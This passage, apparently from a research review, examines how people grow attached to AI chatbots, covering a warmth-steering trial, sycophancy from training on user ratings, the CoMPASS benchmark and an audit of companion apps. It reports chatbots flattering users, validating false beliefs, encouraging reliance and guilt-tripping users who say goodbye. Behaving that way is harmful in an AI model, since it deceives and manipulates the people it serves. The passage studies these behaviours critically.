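Attachment rose too, by 61% among the active users and 28% among the others, though the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 2 to 64 percentage points. By the end, 40% of the active users agreed that they felt attached to the AI. One of them cried when she said goodbye to ChatGPT, and thought it was because of its "knowing so much about me that others, even my close friends, do not". But 21 of the 45 people whose attachment increased said it was not emotional, citing the AI's unnatural style, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of shared experiences.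 Scores on a questionnaire about dependence on AI did not rise more among active users than among the others.

The researchers deliberately recruited lonely people, then paid and reminded them to keep talking. Five weeks under those conditions can't show how many people would have continued without payment or reminders, or whether the effect would have lasted after the novelty wore off.

A much larger survey, of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, also points to a link between feeling supported and becoming attached. It was published in *Technology in Society* in 2026. According to the online magazine Silicon Canals, perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment. This support included privacy, freedom from judgment and reduced loneliness, and other experiments trace the reduced loneliness partly to feeling heard. About a fifth of respondents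 named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets.

Some of the survey's signs of attachment are weak. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*, which describes a survey of the same size in the same four countries, reports that 60% of respondents used polite language with chatbots and 35% missed them after a break. Many people say "please" to a machine out of habit, so only the second figure suggests a bond. The researchers also questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether support produces attachment or whether people already fond of a chatbot find it more supportive.

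Respondents with larger social networks were more attached, which the researchers had not expected. This finding fits the unmet-need explanation poorly, unless these people have company but lack a closer listener.

### The bond with a mental health chatbot

Psychotherapists try to make patients feel understood because it helps build a therapeutic bond, meaning mutual liking and trust. A patient who trusts her therapist is more likely to talk about what troubles her and to try what the therapist suggests. Makers of mental health chatbots hope users will form a similar bond with the program.

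Researchers at the University of Sussex analyzed feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app. As Welstead (2025) reports in *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close*, users saw their wellbeing improve when they developed emotional intimacy with the chatbot. The bond may have helped them, but people who are getting better may also grow fond of whatever they are using. Moylan and Doherty describe a smaller study suggesting that users can benefit without much of a bond. Ten students aged 16 to 19 talked to Wysa for ten minutes a day for a week. Their stress fell, but the researchers thought that relieving loneliness would take a deeper bond.

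Professionals are harder to convince. Moylan and Doherty, at University College Dublin, asked eight people who work in mental health and social care, some of them still in training, to try Wysa and Replika while playing the role of a client. The participants found the care generic, worried that it could make users dependent, and gave both chatbots medium to low scores on a trust questionnaire. By contrast, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that outside raters judged AI replies to be more compassionate than those of human experts.

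Professional training may explain some of the disagreement, since a crisis volunteer knows what a reply to a suicidal caller should contain. The eight were also describing made-up problems, and a stock phrase probably sounds more generic to someone testing the program than to someone in distress. Some of the real users whose reviews Haque and Rubya collected had become so attached to a mental health chatbot that they preferred it to friends and family.

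### Users who know and feel it anyway

The label experiments involved strangers and short encounters, whereas people in long relationships with chatbots have had months to absorb that they are talking to software. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had sentience or rights. They found this combination uncomfortable, but they remained attached.

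*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that emotionally responsive replies were also among the features behind teenagers' relationships with chatbots, along with constant availability, memory and roleplay. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi used a language model to search 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities for those that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written, and analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them.

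The paper groups these features by what they give the user. Replies that respond to what she has just typed make the relationship feel current, memory gives it a history, and a consistent character gives her someone to have it with. The chatbot doesn't need to have feelings for this to happen, and users felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew it was artificial. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their collection shows that these feelings occur among probable teenagers but can't be used to estimate how many teenagers have them.

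Users thus still feel understood when they know the speaker is a machine, though somewhat less. Knowing this only slightly lowers their sense of being accurately understood. It lowers their sense of connection more, by about a point on a seven-point scale after a single reply, but some connection remains and can grow. These results count against the prediction that users feel much less understood once they know. They fit the attachment explanation better, which predicts that a label matters mainly when it makes a reply seem less caring. None of these experiments gave people the full explanation of the program that Weizenbaum had in mind, but ordinary users don't get one either. The nurse has known that ChatGPT is a program since her first question about the landlord, so the comfort she gets from it each morning already reflects that knowledge.

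## What happens to liking and wanting over weeks of use

After a bad shift, the nurse opens ChatGPT, types out what happened and feels better. After the next one, she opens it sooner. People tend to repeat whatever takes an unpleasant feeling away, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Each time the distress returns and she goes back to the chatbot, she gains another memory of it helping and has fewer recent memories of anything else helping.

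For the cycle to start and continue, relief must be real but brief, and there is some evidence that it is both. De Freitas notes that in his earlier experiments, a companion chatbot made people less lonely each day for a week, but the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, reports that mildly distressed users felt better mostly on the day they used the chatbot and then got worse. The worsening may have come from the chatbot or from their original troubles, but either would give them a reason to open the app again.

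A woman who rings her brother whenever work upsets her goes through the same cycle, but most people wouldn't call her dependent on him. To tell a comforting habit from a dependency, researchers have borrowed the distinction between liking and wanting from the study of addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to repeat it. The two normally go together, but a man who has smoked for thirty years may barely enjoy cigarettes and still go out in the rain to buy some. If the nurse returns to the chatbot because she enjoys it, she should return less as the novelty wears off. If she enjoys it less but wants it as much as ever, something other than enjoyment is bringing her back.

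### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues applied this test in the four-week British trial whose preliminary survey supplied the figures on emotional use of AI. They needed to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking, meaning how much it acts as if it wants to befriend its user, while keeping the rest of its behavior the same. Relationship-seeking covers humanlike behavior, such as jokes, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience, and behavior that builds a bond, such as confiding a little more each time.

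The researchers used a steering vector to control how warm or cold the model was, rather than instructing it, because users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions and nobody knows whether "very warm" is twice as warm as "warm". A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through dozens of layers before the model produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one of those layers.

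To find a suitable vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first reply in each pair more likely and the second less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the steered model works with

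*h* + λ*v*

where the multiplier λ sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as its developer released it. At +1 it gets a full copy of the vector and is at its warmest, and at −1 it is at its coldest. The trial used these three settings and the two halfway between them, −0.5 and +0.5.

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated it as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but not noticeably less coherent. In automated tests, a step in λ changed the model's behavior about three times as much as the equivalent step in written instructions changed GPT-4o's.

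The 2,028 participants talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, for a total of 20 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to personal topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. People chose from a menu of 25 topics. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

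### Less pleasure, more sadness at stopping

After every conversation, people rated on a 100-point scale how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

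People's enjoyment of a warm chatbot faded by only about three points in a month. The gap in enjoyment between warm and cold chatbots narrowed, with slightly more than half of the change due to people coming to like the cold one more. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two throughout the month, which suggests that people were tiring of the chatbot's charm but had not changed their minds about its usefulness. Personal conversations also lost their appeal. People initially liked the chatbot more when they discussed their own lives than when they debated policy, but over the whole month they found the personal conversations about four points less helpful.

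As their main measure of wanting, the researchers asked people at the end of each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They call this separation distress. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on it than users of the cold ones. Scores also rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and they rose faster with warmer chatbots.

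The rise in sadness is harder to interpret than the difference between warm and cold versions because it came mainly in the final week, when the conversations ended for good instead of pausing until Monday. People may have been sadder because they were losing more, even if they were no more attached than before. This would affect every group, so it can't by itself explain why sadness rose faster with warmer versions, but that extra rise was small and only just statistically significant.

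Kirk and colleagues point out that liking can fade in a healthy relationship too. A couple married for ten years may be less excited to see each other than in their first month but much more attached. Normally, though, they also know each other better by then. In the trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, even as they grew sadder about stopping the conversations. The researchers combined ratings of feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts into one measure. The warm versions scored 10 points higher than the cold ones, but scores fell by 1.7 points a week overall and faster with warmer versions.

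This conflicts with the trial by Chandra and colleagues, whose mostly lonely recruits found the AI more empathetic as the weeks passed. But the questions differed, and someone can find a chatbot empathetic without feeling personally understood. The British sample was more than twenty times as large and resembled the adult population, so it is probably the better guide for most people, though it may be a worse guide for lonely people.

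A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations was no more engaging or likeable than one that didn't, although 84% of the people who used it thought it remembered them. A third of the people whose chatbot had no memory also thought it remembered them, and people were more likely to think this when the chatbot was warm. Some of the feeling of being remembered may therefore come from a friendly tone.

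Liking and attachment both peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to λ = 0.5 and were lower at full strength. Similarly, most people would like a new colleague who asks after their daughter, but would be uncomfortable if she called them her closest friend in her second week. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with addictive drugs, where a larger dose usually deepens dependence, and think people may have some defenses against a chatbot that is too affectionate. However, a company would not need to make its chatbot excessively warm to encourage attachment. In the researchers' survey of 100 models, the typical 2025 release had a strength of about 0.3, not far below the peak.

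These results count against the prediction that reliance fades as users notice the machine's limits. Users apparently did notice, since they felt less understood, yet their sadness at stopping did not fall. The attachment explanation, that each comforting exchange deepens the bond, fits the results better. But it does not easily explain why the bond grew while users felt less understood, unless routine or relief was sustaining it.

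### Saying goodbye

Reporting sadness on a questionnaire takes little effort, so at the end of the trial the researchers gave people a choice between leaving at once and spending extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye. Those who did had an average separation distress score of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once.

Some of these goodbyes must be good manners, since 28% of the single-session group said goodbye to a chatbot they had only just met. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a rough estimate of what a month of contact adds, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups. People willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may be fonder of chatbots, or more conscientious about finishing things properly.

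Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but people were also keen to say goodbye to the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ reliably on average. The researchers suspect that people were curious to see how the coldest version would respond. After saying goodbye to it, 15.8% of people felt worse, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye can be a sign of attachment or of curiosity, and counting goodbyes alone doesn't distinguish the two.

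The researchers also asked how likely people were to seek company or emotional support from an AI in future. After adjusting for answers given before the trial, users of warm versions scored almost 6 points higher than users of cold ones, and people who had discussed personal topics scored 7 points higher than those who had debated policy. In the single-session group, neither warmth nor topic had a detectable effect a month later. People who were sadder about stopping also expected to seek more AI companionship. This would be expected if the cycle reinforces itself, but someone who simply likes chatbots would also score high on both questions.

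### Four profiles, and one extra case in 23

Average liking can fall because some people lose interest while average wanting rises because others become attached. To see whether the two diverged within the same person, Kirk and colleagues looked at each participant's own trend in liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and in wanting (separation distress), and sorted people into four profiles. The share of participants in each profile, given below, comes from an earlier version of the paper.

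| | Wanting rises | Wanting does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rises** | Aligned engagement: 44.8% | Healthy satiation: 12.7% |
| **Liking falls** | Signs of dependency: 23.4% | Aligned disengagement: 19.1% |

People with the first profile enjoy the conversations more each week and are sorrier each Friday when they stop. Those with the second also enjoy them more but don't mind stopping. Those in aligned disengagement lose interest altogether. Only people who enjoy the conversations less but are sorrier to stop show the pattern the researchers were looking for, and they make up 23.0% of participants in the current version of the paper.

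Almost a quarter of people fit the dependency profile within a month, but the profile reflects only the direction of change and doesn't show that they became dependent. The four shares add up to 100%, so even people who hardly changed were put in one of the groups. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 points to 10 while her liking fell from 80 to 78 would count as showing signs of dependency, though she would hardly notice if the chatbot vanished. The profile was also common among users of the cold versions, which few people would expect to be habit-forming.

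The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. They report an odds ratio of 1.28, which they translate into one additional person with the dependency profile for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Readers often take an odds ratio of 1.28 to mean 28% more cases, but it means 28% higher odds.

Odds compare the people who have something with the people who don't. If 20 people in 100 have the profile, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. To turn it into a number of people, one has to know how common the profile is in the comparison group. The paper gives only the overall figure of 23.0%, but a share of about 20.8% among users of cold versions fits all the reported numbers:

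- The odds with a cold version are 0.208 / 0.792 = 0.2626.
- The odds with a warm version are 1.28 times as high: 0.2626 × 1.28 = 0.3361.
- Converted back into a share, that is 0.3361 / 1.3361 = 0.2516, or about 25.2%.
- The difference between 25.16% and 20.8% is 4.36 percentage points, and 100 / 4.36 = 22.9.

The two shares average 23.0%, as expected if the unsteered version falls between them. About six in 23 users of a warm version would show the profile, compared with about five in 23 users of a cold one, an increase of about 21% in the number of cases.

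The number of extra cases depends heavily on what share of people would have the profile with a cold chatbot. If only 2% did, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case in about 180 people. Severe dependency is presumably much rarer than this loose profile, so the figure of one in 23 can't be applied to it.

In real life, people who use a warm chatbot for company also tend to talk to it about themselves. The earlier version of the paper compared people who did both with people who debated policy with a cold chatbot, and estimated one extra case for every 12 people. The same method gave an estimate of one extra case for every 20 people for warmth alone, so the combination looked considerably riskier. The researchers tested only whether companionship raised the risk, not whether it lowered it.

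### A better mood, but no better health

Attachment to a chatbot is no cause for concern if it benefits the user. Kirk and colleagues found that using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month made no meaningful difference to the average user's emotional or social health. They measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined them into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by −0.02 and 0.05 standard deviations on these scores, and the margins of error rule out a difference much larger than 0.1 in either direction.

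People felt better right after a conversation with a warm version than with a cold one, by about 3 points out of 100. The cycle depends on this relief, which also shrank over the weeks.

Topic mattered slightly more than warmth. People who talked about their own lives for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. But they were not measurably worse off than the single-session group, while the policy debaters were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an opportunity cost, because the personal conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. That's plausible, but it rests on comparing two groups to which the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people, and it isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

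The trial also left out the first step of the nurse's cycle, in which she opens the app because she is upset. Participants opened theirs on a schedule, because the researchers had paid them to, and picked a subject from a menu. People who aren't upset when they open a chatbot have little chance to learn that it relieves distress, so the trial may underestimate how strongly people come to want a chatbot they turn to when upset. On the other hand, people who would have given up on the chatbot in the first week kept talking to it because they were in a study.

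Another limitation is that the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading systems even in spring 2025, when the trial ran. People may tire less quickly of a model that converses better. The trial also provides little evidence about people in serious trouble, since it sampled the general population. Lonelier participants and heavy users of AI were more susceptible to its effects than others.

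### Word games kept more people

Checking whether people return to a chatbot when nobody is paying them is a simpler test of wanting than asking them about sadness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They used screenshots to check that people did so. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked participants whether they had continued.

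Of the 65 chatbot users who answered, 14 (22%) had carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). At the time of the follow-up, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted before the study that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it turned out to be much less habit-forming.

This result counts against the view that a companion chatbot will hook a contented person within weeks. Replika's maker designed it for attachment, people used it on more than six days out of seven, and most of them stopped as soon as they could. But people can keep up a habit without depending on it, and they may have carried on with Wordle simply because it has a new puzzle every day that takes five minutes. Above all, the study measured how many people went back, not how badly they wanted to. One or two of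 the six people out of 65 may have come to need Replika, but a sample of this size can't show whether they had.

The researchers had also asked the chatbot users not to disclose sensitive information, to protect their privacy. This removed much of what creates closeness, and a person who can't tell the chatbot what is wrong will get little relief from it.

One result does hint at wanting. At the end of the first and second weeks, the Replika users were more likely than the players to say that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, and it had disappeared by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But the questions didn't specify who or what should meet these needs, so talking to Replika may have made people want either a friend or more time with Replika.

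Interest also faded with chatbots that predate large language models. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. Over time, people liked it less and told it less about themselves. In the British trial, which used a language model, the conversations also lost their appeal, but the people who discussed personal topics grew more comfortable confiding in the chatbot relative to those who debated policy. The difference was 4 points after the first week and 9 points after the fourth.

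Breaks from AI don't seem to leave most people craving it either. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who had gone without AI reported using it less than a control group did two weeks after the break ended. Usage records also showed a drop, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Even committed users often stop. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered a second survey roughly a year after the first no longer used chatbots. These findings suggest that only a minority of people keep wanting AI. They don't contradict the British trial, in which most people did not have the dependency profile, but they make it less likely that the profile usually leads to lasting use.

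### The cycle in users' own conversations

Experimenters can assign people conversations but not distress, so researchers have to look for the full cycle in conversations that people start on their own. These are private and hard to obtain. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is working from court documents and from conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Court cases, however, involve the relationships that went most badly wrong. Hong Shen, a member of the team, says that attachment "emerges over time", which makes the early signs hard to spot.

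In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations closer to everyday use, which adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for research. After excluding transcripts that consisted only of role-playing stories, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five coders read each one and marked every message that showed any of 14 behaviors the researchers associate with relying too much on a chatbot.

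Several of the conversations follow the cycle closely. One man told a Character.AI persona called Psychologist about a girl he liked, whose behavior toward him had changed. He asked it for help with stress and negative thoughts, found its advice useful and said he meant to come back. Later he asked it whether he should keep living as he was. A young woman told a persona called Lexa about her stepfather, her mother and her boyfriend, thanked it for the relief, and returned with more troubles. When Lexa encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one, so the need that had brought her there remained unmet.

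Two other users seem to have kept wanting a chatbot that they liked less. A woman in a romantic relationship with a persona named Alaric complained that it no longer sent her the messages, flowers and poems it used to, and felt it had lost interest in her. She kept talking to it and said she felt guilty for not making more time for it. De Freitas expects this kind of sense of responsibility to keep people from leaving. Another woman confided in a persona called Gackt, which was sometimes harsh with her and, she felt, blamed her for her problems. She kept asking for its advice, and told it that venting to an AI made her sad because it felt as though she had no one else.

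These cases show that the cycle occurs, and the counts give some idea of how often. Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the 14 behaviors in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63%), but in only about a tenth of users' messages. Some of the behaviors are innocent. The most frequent was talking about one's private life, and the study counted one user as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion for asking about its life as a spy. A narrower category, turning to the chatbot for comfort or emotional support, appeared in 16 transcripts.

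The coders found only one case of compulsive return, the behavior closest to wanting without liking. This is weaker evidence against dependency than it appears, because a transcript contains only what people type, and someone opening an app for the tenth time in one night is unlikely to mention it. Most of the records may also have been too short to show the pattern. Half of the histories with usable timestamps covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short for anyone to tire of a chatbot, let alone keep wanting it afterwards.

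Nguyen and colleagues also looked for harm from the relationship, such as distress, lost confidence or dependency, and found it in 12 transcripts. It often occurred alongside the reliance behaviors, partly because the coders could record a user's need for the chatbot both as emotional dependence, a form of reliance, and as dependency, a form of harm.

Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that coders marked for reliance. Longer conversations tend to collect more marks, so this share is partly due to how much those five people wrote. But if strong reliance is as uneven as it looks here, an average change of a few points across 2,000 people could mean that most of them hardly changed while a few changed a lot.

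## How training and product design encourage users to return

The nurse returns to ChatGPT because it comforts her well and is available every morning, and OpenAI is responsible for both. In structural reinforcement, lasting product features like these strengthen a user's bond with a chatbot. Some of these features come from how a company trains the model, and others, such as memory or a subscription, are part of the app around it.

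### Training on single replies

Once a model can predict text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. These signals might include whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

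The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher overall. In an invented example, the nurse complains about her sister. In a flattering reply, the chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, and in a frank one it adds that her sister may have felt ignored. On the company's main signal, the frank reply scores 7 out of 10 and the flattering one scores 6. On a second signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the frank reply scores 4 and the flattering one scores 8.

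- If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply wins by 6.7 to 6.2.
- If user approval counts for 30% instead of 10%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.1.

A user can press the thumbs-up button within seconds of reading a chatbot's reply. It may take weeks to learn whether the reply helped her make up with her sister, and by then nobody connects the outcome with the reply. A developer could try to reward long-term results, but would have to wait for them and separate the effect of one reply from everything else in her life.

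In the British trial, the warm chatbots' lead in how engaging users found them shrank by more than half over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on short-term preferences, such as ratings of first conversations, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

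According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

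OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company has not shown how much each change contributed. The update was also live too briefly to show whether it made anyone more dependent.

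### Agreement and the wish to return

People approve of agreement even when it is bad advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. For ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, if the paper's figure of 48% higher means percentage points, as it appears to. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

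Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. (A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with the same title included only two of them, with 1,604 people.) In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. After eight exchanges, those with the agreeable model were surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher. When asked how likely they were to return to it with similar questions, they averaged 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The paper's figure of 13% is the increase in this average rating, not in the number of people who would return.

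In the other two experiments, people read replies to an imagined dilemma. Agreement made them more inclined to return, but a friendlier, more humanlike style made no reliable difference. People were less inclined to return when they thought an AI had written the reply, but agreement still increased their interest. This fits the product-incentives explanation, since the incentive to flatter remains even when replies are labeled as AI-written.

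The researchers compared agreement only with disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people avoiding disapproval rather than seeking agreement. An intention stated after one conversation is also weak evidence of what someone will do a month later.

### What training for warmth does

Developers who train a model to be warmer can also make it more agreeable without intending to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on consequential tasks. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with the largest increases when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models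 were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

The researchers had not taught the models any false facts. In a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for rewriting replies to make them warmer called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but required every factual detail to stay the same. Perhaps the models became less accurate because people seldom correct someone they are comforting, so comforting and not correcting go together in human writing.

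Kirk and colleagues found a similar link when they tested the steering vector that made their chatbot warmer or colder. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in their British trial. Most measures of knowledge and reasoning barely changed within the range they used on people. The warm chatbots in the trial were therefore probably more agreeable too, and some of the attachment that the researchers attribute to warmth may have come from agreement.

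### Which models encourage a bond

Models have become warmer over time. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), or about 2.4 points over two and a half years. In a similar test, adding one full copy of the steering vector raised the score by about the same amount. Training on short-term approval would produce this trend, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

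A single reply doesn't show how a model behaves once a user has grown attached to it, so the benchmark *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. A language model played one of four invented users, such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In some conversations, the user never tried to form a bond. In others, the user gradually treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection for it, handed decisions over to it, or did all three. The language model that played the user also scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the user).

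The table shows average scores over all conversations, including those in which the user sought no bond. All eight models were free for consumers to use in April 2026, and the scores don't cover models released since then.

| Model | Accepts being treated as a person | Returns affection | Encourages reliance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
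| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Almost all the averages are below 1, so most models were neutral or better overall. The differences between models grew when the user escalated in all three ways. By the twelfth exchange, Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models scored above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

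The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and judged the replies, and its developer, Anthropic, also made the two models that scored best. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest overall score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times under the first judge. No human raters checked either judge.

Larger and smaller models from the same company scored similarly. Singh and colleagues infer that the differences between companies come from choices such as how each company trains its models after they have learned to predict text. The researchers didn't vary the training themselves, but if they are right, a company can reduce this behavior without making its model less capable.

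### What the app adds

An app can make a model harder to leave by keeping it available at all hours. Friends need sleep and may tire of hearing about the same problem. One person whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed took some problems to a chatbot rather than to friends and family because people "get fatigued" by constant complaints. A user who can always turn to a chatbot also has few chances to find out whether a bad mood would have passed on its own.

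Memory and a persona can make a chatbot harder to replace, since users who switch to a rival app would have to repeat the personal details they had already shared. But the emotional effect of these features may be modest. In the British trial, memory shifted people's view of the chatbot from tool toward friend by only 3 points out of 100 and made little difference to most other measures. Notifications can bring users back on days when they hadn't thought of opening the app, although none of the trials described so far varied notifications.

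Companies also earn more when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps: Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish. Three showed advertisements, and all but Flourish sold premium extras. Advertising earns more the longer people talk, and a subscription earns money until they cancel. Users who are fond of a character have a reason to talk longer, keep subscribing and buy extras that bring them closer to it. The apps need such users because they lose many others over time.

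### Replies to a goodbye

Users face the most direct pressure to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They ran this test 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, hints that the user would miss something by leaving, or a character grabbing the user's arm.

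Manipulative replies made up 59% of responses to goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the share to 31% across all 1,200 goodbyes. Accounts of the audit also differ on the number of apps because some leave out Flourish. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that five of six companies used the tactics, while De Freitas later described an audit of five platforms, all of which used them.

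Many people leave a conversation without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, though farewells were more common in long conversations. If users of the five apps behave similarly, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

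| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's main claim is that the tactics raised engagement up to 14-fold, but the comparison is with people who got the neutral reply, who sent almost no further messages. The hint kept people talking out of curiosity, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back. About three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as they might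 to a person.

The experiment didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day, and staying another minute and a half is not dependency. The participants had also only just started using the chatbot, so they had little reason to feel guilty about leaving it. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

### Design or by-product

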